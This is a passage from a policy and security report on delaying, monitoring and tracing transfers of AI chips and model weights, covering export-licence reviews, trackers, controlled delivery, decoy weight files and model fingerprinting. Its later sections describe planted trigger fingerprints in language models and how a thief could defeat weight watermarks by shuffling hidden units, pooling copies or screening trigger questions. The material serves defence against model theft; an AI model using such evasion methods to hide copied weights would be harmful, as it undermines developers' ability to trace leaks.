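A physical limit also restricts the developer's own staff. Under a companion control, *SC 7.21*, each enclave occupies a single building and has no direct network connection to any other enclave. Anyone moving more data than the cap allows must carry it on encrypted drives, under guard. This is tolerable for delivering a finished model to a second site once a month, but it makes training one model across several sites very hard.

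There is no public evidence that any developer has installed such a limiter. The online edition of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) aims for protection against states by 2028 or 2029, so the hardware cap is a published requirement that has not yet been tested as a defence.

### Holds on chips and computing

A seller or an official can delay a transfer of chips by holding the shipment. If the sale needs an American export licence, the review also delays it. A 1995 executive order gives the government 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, not counting time spent waiting for more information from the applicant. Other departments have 30 days to comment, and the Commerce Department treats a department that doesn't reply as having no objection.

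Customs officers have much less time, because American rules require an exporter to file details of an air shipment only two hours before departure, or of a sea shipment 24 hours before loading. Officers can open a crate, detain it or order the carrier to unload it, but first someone has to identify it among everything else leaving that day. A warning from the seller or its bank is therefore more useful if it arrives before the crate reaches the airport.

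Delaying a transfer of chips by a month costs an honest buyer a small part of the chips' price. At $35,000 each, 757 H100s cost about $26.5 million. A buyer that planned to rent them out at $2 per chip-hour would lose about $1.1 million in 30 days, or 4% of the price. The loss is larger if the buyer has already promised the computing power to someone else.

A cloud provider can build a delay into the way it opens accounts. It might start a new customer with 64 chips and supply the other 693 after checking the customer's parent company and source of funds. In a month, the 64 chips would do as much work as the full cluster does in two and a half days. If the customer turns out to be a front, it has gained very little, and an honest customer can use the month to set up its software.

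### The AI OVERWATCH Act

The *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would add another wait before the government could license advanced chips for China. The Commerce Department would have to send two congressional committees a copy of each application at least 30 days before approving it. The department would also have to name the buyer and the number of chips, and certify that it had an enforceable way to make sure the buyer would not support China's military, intelligence or surveillance work. The same process would apply to Russia, Iran and a few other countries.

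Congress could stop the licence by enacting a joint resolution within the 30 days. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, compares this to the power Congress has had since 1976 to review arms sales. Judging by that precedent, Congress would seldom block a licence. The President can veto a joint resolution, and the licence would come from his own administration. Congress has never stopped an arms sale by joint resolution. In 2019 it passed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and other countries, but President Trump vetoed them all and the Senate failed to override him.

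The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), introduced in April, does not provide for a joint resolution. It keeps the 30-day wait and extends it to 60 days for applications that reach Congress between 10 July and 7 September, a period that includes the August recess. Members could use the time to object in public or pass an ordinary law. If they did neither, the department could issue the licence.

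Early notice could still have changed the argument over Nvidia's H200. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes licensing records that the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee published on 19 November. By 11 May, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent, which the Pentagon now lists as a Chinese military company. None had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. Under either bill, the committees would have received each application before approval, at least six months before the public saw the records.

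The Senate bill also contains bans that don't depend on a review. Commerce would have to refuse licences for chips with a TPP of 21,000 or more. That covers Nvidia's B200, at about 36,000, but not the H200, which has a TPP of 15,832, the same as the H100. The department would also have to reject every application, including for H200s, until 14 days after it had sent Congress a national AI strategy. The bill sets no deadline for the strategy, so officials who were slow to write it could prolong that ban for years.

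The act's supporters are trying to pass it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. The Senate's version included the act, according to a July announcement by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The House-passed version had no comparable provisions, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026). In a December report for Business Standard, Eastland cites unnamed people who said that leaders of both chambers had agreed to attach the act to the final bill. Negotiators had not yet released the text, and Congress had not passed the bill.

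Accounts differ on how long the revised act bans chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. Eastland says at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues call the ban permanent. Both may be right, because the original House bill would let officials change its definition of a controlled chip 18 months after they delivered the strategy. A ban with no end date could therefore weaken at that point. Neither account mentions the 30-day review, which may have been dropped during the negotiations.

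The Trump administration has worked on the text but has not endorsed it. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the White House added provisions on Chinese access to chips in overseas data centres.

Opponents argue that delay and uncertainty will drive customers to other suppliers. A former congressman makes this case in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). He voted in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and says foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts. He also notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. The satellite example is a fair warning about bans and open-ended reviews, but it is less persuasive against a fixed 30-day wait, which a customer can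 plan around by ordering a month earlier.

### How British banks wait for consent

Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, a British bank that suspects a payment involves criminal money risks committing an offence if it makes the payment without permission. It can ask the National Crime Agency for consent, and may make the payment if the agency doesn't respond within seven working days. If the agency refuses, the bank must wait another 31 days while investigators decide whether to ask a court to freeze the money. Judges can extend the 31 days to as many as 217.

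The bank generally can't tell the customer why a transfer is delayed, because a warning could be a crime. This can be very hard on someone who has done nothing wrong. Jayesh Shah, an HSBC customer, sued the bank for more than $300 million after it delayed several of his transfers in 2006 and 2007. He said the delays and the bank's failure to explain them had led the authorities in Zimbabwe to seize his investments there. The High Court ruled for HSBC in 2012 because the bank's suspicion had been genuine.

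The rule also produces many weak reports. Bank staff can face prosecution for letting a payment through but rarely suffer for holding one up, so they tend to report anything doubtful. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in England and Wales, found in 2019 that many reports were of poor quality and took up investigators' time. The government has since allowed banks to make some small payments without asking permission first.

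American chip sellers who can't explain a red flag can report it to BIS and wait, but BIS has no equivalent deadline for answering. With a deadline, an honest buyer would know when to expect a decision. But seven working days would be too short for most chip cases, since an officer may have to visit a warehouse in another country. Treating silence as consent would also be riskier for chips, because servers in China are usually beyond an American court's reach, whereas a British court may still be able to freeze money in the account that receives it.

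### When a delay fails

A delay is useful only if somebody investigates in the meantime. If a thief starts using the whole 800-gigabyte allowance at six on a Friday evening, the theft finishes at midnight on Saturday, and an alert that nobody reads until Monday comes too late to stop it. A company that relies on a cap needs people on duty all weekend, or a system that closes the connection automatically when nobody responds within an hour or two.

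Having too few reviewers can be almost as bad as having none. If a company places 40 transfers a day on hold and each takes two hours to review, it needs ten people working eight-hour days. With five, the backlog grows by 20 a day and reaches 400 after 20 working days. By then sales staff will be demanding that somebody clear it, and the quickest way is to approve everything.

A deadline creates a similar problem if the transfer goes ahead automatically when time runs out, because a smuggler can then wait out the review. For weights, the connection should stay closed when a hold expires, because the developer can't recall weights once they've been copied. For chips and computing, a company can protect honest customers from long delays by passing an overdue case to a senior manager, who has to decide within a day or two and sign the decision. That manager should have no stake in the sale,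 since insiders at Super Micro allegedly worked to get the company's holds lifted.

The sender may also use the delay to find another route. An intruder who hits a cap may look for the encrypted drives that staff use for large transfers, so the developer should store the keys apart from the drives. If a distributor puts a chip order on hold, the buyer can place the same order with another distributor the next morning. The first distributor can't block that sale itself, but it can give BIS the buyer's name, address and payment details, and BIS can warn the other sellers. If the buyer has a new front company ready, the payment details may be the only useful part of the warning.

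## Letting a transfer proceed under watch

Seizing a crate of smuggled servers keeps the chips out of China, but it may not reveal who ordered them. Investigators therefore sometimes let a suspect shipment travel and secretly follow it to the buyer. Regulators also let risky transfers go ahead when they decide that a sale is worth permitting under certain conditions, but in those cases the buyer has agreed to be monitored.

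### Trackers in server shipments

American agents have hidden location trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they thought smugglers might divert to China, according to Reuters' *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025). BIS typically takes part, sometimes with the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations. In one 2024 case, a shipment of Dell servers with Nvidia chips had large trackers on the boxes, smaller ones inside the packaging and others in the servers. These details come from unnamed sources. Dell said it wasn't aware of any such government programme. Nvidia said it doesn't install secret trackers in its products, but that doesn't rule out agents adding them.

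Where agents place a tracker affects how far they can follow a shipment. In the Super Micro case, a contractor allegedly repacked the servers in unmarked boxes before they went to China. A tracker in the original packaging would have stayed behind, showing agents only where the repacking took place. To follow the servers to the buyer, agents would have needed a tracker inside one of them.

Agents sometimes get a judge's warrant for a tracker and sometimes rely on administrative approval. One of the sources told Reuters that a warrant makes it easier for prosecutors to use the tracking information. Customs officers used this method as early as 1985, when they intercepted a crate from Hughes Aircraft at a Houston airport with a search warrant and put a tracker in it.

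Nobody outside the government knows how well trackers work on chip smugglers. Reuters couldn't establish when agents started using them or how often they do, and it didn't link any tracker to a seizure or conviction in a chip case. Smugglers know about them. Two resellers in China said they regularly search diverted servers for trackers, and a court filing from August 2025 quotes a message telling one defendant to look carefully for them. A smuggler who finds one learns that someone is investigating, and can abandon the shipment or change the route.

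### Controlled delivery

Controlled delivery means letting contraband travel under supervision. Drawing on what witnesses told his office, Horowitz (2012), in *Statement of Michael E. Horowitz, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice*, defines it as an operation in which agents keep the goods under surveillance or other control, and make arrests or seize the goods at the point of transfer. The 2000 United Nations convention against transnational organised crime, which the United States and China have both joined, defines it more broadly as letting suspect goods pass out of, through or into a country with the knowledge and supervision of its authorities, in order to investigate an offence and identify the people involved.

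Under the convention, governments decide on international deliveries case by case. If the countries concerned consent, officers may intercept the goods and send them on intact, or remove or replace some or all of them first. Police normally also need a surveillance team and a place where they will make the arrests.

Replacing the goods would work well for chips. Suppose agents intercept an order of 27 eight-chip servers. If they take the chips out of 26 servers and leave one working in case the buyer tests one, they risk losing 8 chips instead of 216. A buyer who tests several servers at random will probably notice, but a broker in a warehouse may only count the boxes.

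Getting the destination country's consent is a bigger obstacle. China opposes the American chip controls and is unlikely to help enforce them, so agents have to stop a shipment bound for China in the last country on the route that will cooperate. If the servers are about to leave Malaysia for Hong Kong, Malaysian officers need to seize them before they leave, even if nobody has identified the buyer. In the New Jersey relabelling case, agents waited only a day before seizing the equipment. They kept the chips but may have learned less about the buyers than if they had waited longer.

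### The guns lost in Operation Fast and Furious

A gun-trafficking investigation in Arizona shows what can happen without these safeguards. The fullest account is *A Review of ATF's Operation Fast and Furious and Related Matters* (2012), from the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General. In October 2009, a Phoenix gun shop told agents from ATF, the federal agency that enforces US gun laws, about suspicious purchases of AK-47-style rifles. Within about a month, the agents had identified roughly a dozen linked suspects, who had bought at least 341 guns, and learned that some of the guns were turning up in Mexico.

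The agents and prosecutors could have started seizing guns and arresting buyers, but they let the purchases continue because they wanted to catch the group's leaders and find out who was paying and how the guns crossed the border. By December 2010 the suspects had bought 1,961 guns for about $1.5 million. ATF had seized only 105 of them (about 5%), either itself or through other officers. By February 2012 officers in both countries had recovered a total of 710 (36%), but they found many of these only after criminals had used them or carried them to a gun battle.

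On 14 December 2010, Brian Terry, a US border agent, died in a shootout near the Mexican border. Officers found two rifles at the scene that one of the suspects had bought 11 months earlier. Horowitz found that ATF had learned of the purchase within three days and made no effort to find the buyer or seize the rifles.

On one occasion, in February 2010, a tracker helped agents follow a load of guns from a house in Phoenix to a reservation on the Mexican border, where officers stopped the vehicle and seized 41 guns. This was the only seizure that ATF initiated before June. The agents also put trackers on suspects' vehicles, but short battery life limited their value. A tracker can save power by reporting once a day, but a lorry can travel more than 1,000 kilometres between reports.

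The investigators lost the guns and learned little. In December 2009, the Drug Enforcement Administration gave ATF a promising lead, which ATF didn't follow up properly. After eight more months of investigation, including wiretaps, ATF was not much closer to knowing how the group paid for the guns or got them across the border. ATF's deputy director asked for an exit strategy in spring 2010, but nobody carried it out. According to Horowitz, nobody in charge of the case in Phoenix raised a serious concern about letting the purchases continue for so long.

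ATF changed its rules in 2011. Agents who have legal grounds to seize a gun may still wait to identify more suspects, but only if they keep the gun under continuous physical surveillance until they act. They must stop guns from crossing the border even if this ruins the investigation. The Justice Department also told prosecutors in the border states not to tolerate tactics that let guns into Mexico, including controlled deliveries arranged with the Mexican police.

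A smuggled server is less immediately dangerous than a rifle, but an open-ended investigation of chip smugglers could fail in the same way. If agents had let every order through during the alleged three-week rush of Super Micro servers to China, they would have lost thousands of chips before their first monthly review. They could instead have followed one shipment and held the rest.

ATF agents encouraged two gun shops to cooperate in ways that required them to keep selling, and the owners could reasonably assume that ATF was intercepting the guns. If agents ask a chip seller to complete a suspicious sale, the seller should therefore get the request in writing, with the serial numbers and the name of the official responsible.

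### Selling H200s on conditions

The American government took a different kind of risk in January 2026, when it began considering licences for sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the conditions. BIS presumptively refuses applications that lack the required certifications.

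| Condition | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| An independent laboratory in the United States tests chips from every shipment | Chips that are faster than the licence allows | Where the chips go afterwards |
| The exporter certifies that American customers won't wait longer for chips | Whether Chinese orders take supplies from American buyers | What the Chinese buyer does with its chips |
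| The exporter lists remote users from China and seven other places | Declared users with military ties or on a blacklist | Front companies and users who join later |
| The exporter describes the buyer's customer checks and physical security | Poor procedures | Whether the buyer's staff follow them |

The laboratory test is the best designed of these. The laboratory chooses its own sample, so the exporter can't keep faster chips out of it, and is not allowed a financial stake in anyone involved in the sale. Since the chips are made abroad, the test also brings them through American customs. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, eligible H200s that enter the United States on their way to China face a 25% tariff.

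The supply conditions protect American buyers and have little to do with misuse. One caps a company's exports of a product to China and Macau at half the computing power it has shipped to American customers in that product. To export 600,000 H200s there, Nvidia would need to have shipped 1.2 million to American customers.

The rule also covers model weights. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that neither the buyer nor its tenants will pass on weights trained on the chips to anyone the licence doesn't name, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop a tenant from publishing its model's weights, as Chinese developers often do. BIS would notice a published model, though it might struggle to prove which chips had trained it. It would have little chance of noticing if someone gave a military laboratory a copy on a drive.

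These conditions depend heavily on what companies declare before the chips leave. BIS says it will routinely check relevant parts of the certifications, but its officers can't visit a Chinese data centre without the Chinese government's cooperation. Software that reports a chip's location could show that a server had moved, but not who was using it.

The conditions have been tested only briefly. On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping H200s and other Hopper-generation chips to China. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that licensed Hopper sales there had reached $2.4 billion in the previous quarter, about 2% of Nvidia's revenue. Kress gave no reason, but the timing suggests that the scandal over Nvidia's links to Megaspeed played a part. There is no public evidence that a buyer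 had broken its conditions.

It isn't clear how many chips reached Chinese data centres. Financial Express, relaying Reuters, reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, and that several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would buy only 80,000, so that quarter's sales can't have included most of the 600,000. A company with 10,000 H200s has about 13 times the computing power that a Chinese tenant can rent abroad without a licence under the November 2026 rule.

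Halting the sales also weakens the conditions on chips already delivered. A buyer that hopes for another 10,000 chips next year has a strong reason to keep its promises, and loses that reason once sales stop. Nvidia can still withhold support from a buyer that breaks the rules. AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes the company as saying it provides no service or support for unlawfully diverted systems. If sales resume, BIS could use its leverage better by licensing small batches and checking what happened to each before approving the next.

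### Watching an intruder

Security teams face a similar choice when they find an intruder in their network. They can shut the intruder out at once, or wait to see what the intruder wants and which other accounts and machines are compromised. If they close one back door too early, the intruder may notice and switch to another that the team hasn't found.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advised in its 2004 guide to computer incidents that only a highly experienced team, able to disconnect an intruder within seconds, should try waiting to do so. In the 2012 revision, NIST accepted moving an intruder into a sandbox, an isolated environment, but advised against other ways of watching. It warned that a company that knowingly leaves a machine compromised may be liable if the intruder uses it to attack someone else. In April 2025, NIST replaced that guide with a more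 general one based on its Cybersecurity Framework. The framework's examples include balancing a quick recovery against the need to observe the attacker, so the current advice leaves more to the company's judgement.

An early case shows both the benefit and the drawback of waiting. In 1986 Clifford Stoll, who managed computers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, noticed an intruder and decided to watch him. It took most of a year to trace him to Hanover in West Germany, where he was part of a group selling material to the KGB. In that time he tried to break into about 450 other computers and succeeded with more than 30.

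A developer has much less time to respond when an intruder can reach model weights. At 10 gigabits a second, an intruder can copy 375 gigabytes in the five minutes a team takes to react, which is three-quarters of a model compressed to 500 gigabytes. The developer should therefore cut off the weight servers immediately and limit any monitoring to the rest of the network. An intruder who keeps trying to reach the weights will still reveal accounts, tools and outside addresses without getting the file.

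It is very hard to justify letting a real copy go in order to follow it. If *L* is the harm from losing an item for good and *r* is the chance of recovering it before it does any harm, the release makes sense only if what the investigators expect to learn is worth more than:

(1 − *r*) × *L*

Agents who follow a crate of servers closely might have a 95% chance of getting them back, so the investigation has to be worth more than 5% of the harm. For a copied weight file, *r* is close to zero, because the thief may have made other copies. At the $1 billion loss assumed earlier for a harmful transfer, the investigators would have to learn something worth $1 billion that they couldn't learn by blocking the copy. Preventing another equally serious theft might be worth that much, but they could hardly count on doing so in advance.

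Even with an upload cap, letting a transfer run for an hour to watch it is safe only if the team is certain that the thief doesn't already have the rest of the model. At a cap of 800 gigabytes a day, the thief could take about 33 gigabytes in that hour, or 3% of a 1,000-gigabyte model. Nobody can run a model with 3% of its weights, but the thief may already have the other 97%, and a team that has just discovered an intruder rarely knows whether that is so.

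### Decoy weight files

A developer can safely let a thief take a worthless file. Stoll did this in 1987, when he invented a missile-defence project and filled an account with fake documents about it. The intruder spent long enough copying them for technicians to trace the call. Later, someone in Pittsburgh wrote to the laboratory asking for documents that only the fake files mentioned, which suggested that the intruder had passed the files on.

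In a more systematic experiment, published by Ferguson-Walter and colleagues in 2021, more than 130 professional penetration testers attacked a test network. Decoy machines slowed them down even when they were warned to expect deception. These decoys imitated computers rather than files. No developer seems to have published a trial of decoy model weights, so the case for them rests on analogy and some simple arithmetic.

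Suppose a developer stores one real 2-terabyte checkpoint beside four decoys of the same size, and nobody has a legitimate reason to open the decoys. A thief who can't tell them apart has an 80% chance of opening a decoy first and setting off an alarm. Copying all five, or 10 terabytes, would take more than two hours at 10 gigabits a second, compared with 27 minutes for the real checkpoint alone. At about 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing the decoys costs around $160 a month.

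The alarm should also have very few false positives, which matters a lot when thefts are rare. Backup programs and virus scanners open every file they can reach, so the developer has to keep them away from the decoys or treat their reads separately. The developer should tell as few employees as possible which files are real, since an insider who knows will take a real one.

Making a decoy convincing is harder than storing it. A file of random numbers can be the right size, but a thief who loads it will get gibberish and know within minutes that it is fake. An open model of about the same size, saved under the real model's name, would at least write sensible answers, and the developer would lose nothing if the thief kept it. A deliberately damaged copy of the real model is a bad choice, because the thief might be able to repair it with some further training.

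Even a good decoy won't fool every thief. A thief who controls an inference server can see which file it loads, and one who succeeds in taking the decoy can compare its answers with those of the public service. But by then the developer has already received an alert. The developer can let the decoy leave through a connection that carries nothing else, record where it goes, and keep every other route closed.

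### When to allow a monitored release

Before letting a real item go, whoever is in charge should be able to answer yes to four questions:

1. Can officers or the company get the item back if the watchers lose it?
2. Will someone watch it continuously, with a second method if a tracker fails?
3. Has the team fixed a place, date or quantity at which it will stop the transfer, whatever it has learned by then?
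4. Has a named person approved the release in writing and accepted responsibility for the result?

The investigator shouldn't be the person who approves the release, because someone who has spent six months on a case will tend to see a reason to wait another week. ATF's later rules address this by having headquarters monitor sensitive cases, including complex ones with more than 50 guns. An agency could set a similar threshold for chips, such as 100 processors.

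A licensed sale of H200s to China fails on the first question because American officers can't seize chips there. The license conditions may still discourage misuse, but officials shouldn't rely on them to undo a mistake. They should approve the sale only if they could accept the Chinese military getting the chips.

Rented computing is much easier to release under watch, because the chips never leave the provider. If investigators want to know who is behind a suspicious tenant, the provider could let the tenant's training run continue for a week and record who logs in and who pays. A week of a 90-day run gives the tenant about 8% of the computing it wanted. The provider also has to stop the tenant from downloading its checkpoints, whole or in pieces, from the first day.

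## Tracing copied weights

A developer that finds a model online that resembles its own has to establish whether it is a copy and, if so, whose copy leaked. Any feature that all copies share can show that the model is a copy. To find the source of the leak, the developer must have put a different mark in each copy before distributing it.

A feature that identifies a model is called a fingerprint, or a watermark if it was planted. The tests a developer can use depend on what it can get from the suspect.

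| Test | What the developer needs | Can it show which copy leaked? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing weights | The suspect's weights | No |
| Natural fingerprint in the answers | Answers to chosen questions | No |
| Planted trigger | Answers to secret questions | Yes, if each copy has its own triggers |
| Watermark in the weights | The suspect's weights | Yes, if each copy has its own mark |

### Comparing the weights

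Before training a new model, a developer sets its weights to random numbers. Training changes these numbers but leaves traces of their starting values. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses these traces to test whether two models started from separate random weights.

The test relies on hidden units, of which each layer of a language model has thousands. Their order is arbitrary, so swapping unit 5 with unit 900, along with their connections, doesn't change the model's answers. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new material, adjusts the units but leaves them in the same order. The test works as follows:

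1. Take the same layer from both models and measure how closely each unit in one resembles each unit in the other.
2. Pair the units one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Check whether unit 1 is paired with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2 and so on. In a copy, most of them are. In unrelated models, the pairing is a random shuffle.
4. Convert the result into a p-value, which is the chance that two unrelated models would line up at least this well. Repeat for every layer and combine the p-values.

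Zhu and colleagues compared all 210 pairs of 21 models that share the design of Meta's Llama 7B. The test correctly identified all 69 related pairs, often with p-values too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number Meta used to train Llama 2.

The p-value cutoff also sets the false-alarm rate. A developer that accuses only when the p-value is below one in a million will wrongly match about one unrelated model in a million, even if the two models learned from the same data. To check that shared data doesn't cause a match, the researchers trained two nearly identical models on one dataset, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. The test found no relationship between them.

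A thief can defeat this version by shuffling the hidden units, which takes very little computing. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test that doesn't depend on the order of the units. In many models, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, and a thief who reorders one set has to reorder the other the same way to keep the model working. The second test matches one model's units to the other's twice, once using each set of weights, and checks whether the two matchings agree.

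The second test has no mathematical guarantee on false alarms, but its results for 141 unrelated pairs were distributed much like true p-values. It still recognised a copy after the researchers retrained any one of the copy's 32 layers from scratch. They didn't report retraining all the layers at once, which a thief with enough chips might attempt.

A positive result shows that two models share an ancestor, which may have an innocent explanation. For example, the tests link Miqu, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Meta's Llama 2 70B because Mistral built Miqu from Llama 2's published weights. A developer's model may match thousands of others if they were all built from the same public model. To prove copying, the developer would have to show that the suspect model also contains changes found only in its own version.

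The developer can easily get the suspect's weights if someone has posted them online. If a company keeps them on its own servers, the developer may need a court order, and neither side will want to show its weights to the other. A neutral expert could run the test, perhaps on a few layers that the expert chooses.

### Natural fingerprints in the answers

If the suspect model is available only through an API, the developer can compare its outputs with the original's, but overall similarity is a poor guide to whether it was copied. Zhu and colleagues found that the predictions of two independently trained models were closer to Llama 2's than Code Llama's were, even though Meta made Code Llama by training Llama 2 further. Models trained on similar text tend to produce similar outputs, and training a copy on new material can change its outputs.

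Unusual mistakes shared by both models are better evidence of copying. ProFlingo, a method published in 2024, searches for strings of text that make the original model give a particular wrong answer, for example that the sun rises in the north. The strings exploit quirks of that model's weights, so they should have little effect on an unrelated model. The developer sends questions containing these strings to the suspect model and counts how often it gives the chosen wrong answers.

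Suppose a suspect model gives the target answer to 10 of 50 questions, and unrelated models give it 2% of the time. If the questions are independent, an unrelated model would score that high about once in 20 million tries. But if models trained on similar data give the target answer 15% of the time, one in five of them would score 10 or more. The developer therefore has to measure this rate on models that resemble the suspect but are known not to be copies.

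There is less published evidence on how well natural fingerprints survive. *CTCC* (2025) proposes a planted fingerprint and compares it with ProFlingo, a natural one. ProFlingo held up fairly well after fine-tuning and after merging (combining the weights of two models). It did poorly after pruning (deleting part of a model to make it smaller), even though the tests pruned only 10% or 20%.

Natural fingerprints can also be used to make false ownership claims. *iSeal* (2025) points out that anyone with API access to a model can look for its quirks and then claim to own it. A developer can protect itself by choosing its fingerprinting questions before release and publishing a hash of the list. In a dispute, it reveals the list, and the hash proves that it had the questions when the hash was published.

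### Planted triggers

A developer can also train its model to give secret answers to secret questions. Suppose the developer plants ten of these question-answer pairs, and an unrelated model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing each answer. If fine-tuning destroys half of the pairs, a copied model will still get five right, while the chance of an unrelated model getting at least five right is about 1 in 4 trillion.

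The method determines whether half of them survive. *DNF* (2026) compared several methods, including HashChain, whose secret questions look like ordinary ones, and IF, which builds its questions from rare tokens. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) tested SimPrint, which plants a string of bits that the developer can read back from the model's answers.

| Method | What happened to the marked model | What survived |
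|---|---|---|
| HashChain | Two rounds of fine-tuning, on 5,000 examples each | 0% of triggers |
| IF | The same | 100% of triggers |
| HashChain | Merging with another model | Very few triggers once the marked model's share fell to 50% or 60% |
| SimPrint | Fine-tuning on a public set of instructions | 99% to 100% of bits |
| SimPrint | Merging, with a 40% share for the marked model | Every fingerprint, in three model families and with four merging methods |

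HashChain's questions lose their effect because they resemble the ordinary text that the thief trains on. Rare tokens avoid this, but they look strange, so a thief who screens incoming questions can refuse to answer them. *DNF* tries to solve this with triggers that combine a writing style with a particular meaning. Its Shakespearean triggers survived better than those written as computer code.

Each of these papers proposes its own method, so independent tests would be more convincing. Ordinary fine-tuning is also a milder test than a deliberate attempt to remove the mark. *iSeal* reports that its encrypted fingerprint still works when a thief has learned the secret questions or alters the model's answers. With simpler methods, a developer should assume that each trigger is no longer reliable once it has been used in public, and keep some in reserve.

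A planted trigger identifies only copies made after the developer planted it. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of these methods, treats a planted fingerprint as evidence that a model descends from the marked version, and a natural fingerprint as evidence that it descends from the original. If a thief takes an earlier checkpoint, the developer has to rely on natural fingerprints or compare the weights.

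### A different mark in each file

A developer could in principle give each recipient a copy with a different SimPrint bit string, but would have to train every copy separately. Writing the mark directly into the weights is much quicker. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, embedded a 128-bit message this way, which can record when and where a copy was made.

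They first add check bits to the message so that whoever reads it later can correct some errors. They then pick a secret set of weights in one layer. For each bit of the message, they also pick a secret list of plus and minus signs, one for each chosen weight. If the bit is 1, they nudge each weight in the direction of its sign, and if it is 0, they nudge it the other way. All the bits share the same weights, so each weight moves by the sum of its nudges.

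The developer reads a bit by multiplying each chosen weight by its sign and adding up the results. The ordinary weights mostly cancel out because the signs are random, while the nudges for that bit all push the total in the same direction. At the strength Brown and colleagues chose, each bit's total is about six times the typical noise from the ordinary weights.

Marking a layer takes about 0.1 seconds on an Nvidia A100 chip once the weights and data are loaded. The effect on the model's quality is unknown because the paper has no benchmark results for the marked model. The researchers do adjust the changes to the weights so that, to a first approximation, they don't affect how well the model predicts a sample of text. The damage should also depend on how many weights carry the message. By the paper's formula, spreading it over a million weights changes each by about 15% of the layer's normal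 variation, and using only 10,000 weights would make the changes ten times as large.

After fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the bits were wrong and the researchers recovered the whole message. The margin was small, because the 64 check bits guarantee the correction of only about 7 errors in the 511-bit code, or 1.4%, although most of the code is padding that anyone decoding the message can allow for. The fine-tuning was also very light. Llemma, which the weight comparison still recognised, had about 600,000 times as much training.

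Brown and colleagues report no tests of merging, compression or deliberate removal. A thief could scramble the mark by shuffling the hidden units, but the developer could probably restore their order by matching them against those in its original model.

Quick marking could help investigators as well as lawyers. If a server re-marked its weights every hour, investigators could tell from the mark in a stolen file which hour's logs to search. If the developer had marked every layer, a file stolen over several days might have different times in different layers.

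### How much 38 matching bits prove

Suppose a company gives ten recipients copies of a model, each with its own 40-bit mark. A copy appears online and matches one recipient's mark in 38 places. If the leaked model were unmarked and its 40 bits were random, the chance of matching that mark in at least 38 places would be:

(780 + 40 + 1) / 2^40 ≈ 7.5 × 10^-10

The three numbers in the numerator count the ways to get exactly two bits wrong, one wrong and none wrong. The result is about 1 in 1.3 billion. The company compared the leak with ten marks, so the chance of a match with any of them is up to ten times higher, or about 1 in 130 million. If the company had checked 1,000 suspect models before finding this one, the chance would be about 1 in 130,000.

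A leak from another recipient is also very unlikely to produce this result. The company can choose the marks so that any two differ in 20 places. Another recipient's copy would then match this mark in 38 places only if at least 18 of those 20 bits flipped, and fine-tuning wouldn't flip bits that selectively.

The calculation shows that the leaked file almost certainly carries this recipient's mark, but the company still has to rule out several other explanations before concluding that the recipient leaked it.

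| Other explanation | What to check |
|---|---|
| The software that reads the mark is biased | Whether an unmarked copy and some unrelated models match in only about 20 places |
| Staff sent the wrong copy to the wrong recipient | Delivery records, and the hash of each file sent |
| Someone stole the file from the recipient or its cloud provider | Access logs at both companies |
| Someone took the file before the company delivered it | Who opened it between marking and delivery |
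| Someone put this recipient's mark into another copy | Who had access to the marks and the secret signs |

The third row covers breaches like those at Fireworks. A match in either of the last two rows would point to the company's own staff, and a judge may doubt it if the same team held the marks, sent the copies and investigated the leak. The company could deposit the list of marks with an outside party before it sends any copies.

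Recipients could also pool their copies. If two of them averaged their weights, the bits on which their marks agree would survive and the others would become unreliable. The leaked copy's mark would then match each of theirs in about 30 of 40 bits, well short of 38. Larger groups could make a 40-bit mark useless. Gábor Tardos, a mathematician, published codes in 2003 that resist pooling, but their required length grows with the square of the number of people pooling copies.

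### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta began giving approved researchers the weights of the first version of LLaMA, its large language model. On 3 March someone on the message board 4chan posted a link to a torrent of the files. In a torrent, downloaders pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so there is no central copy to delete.

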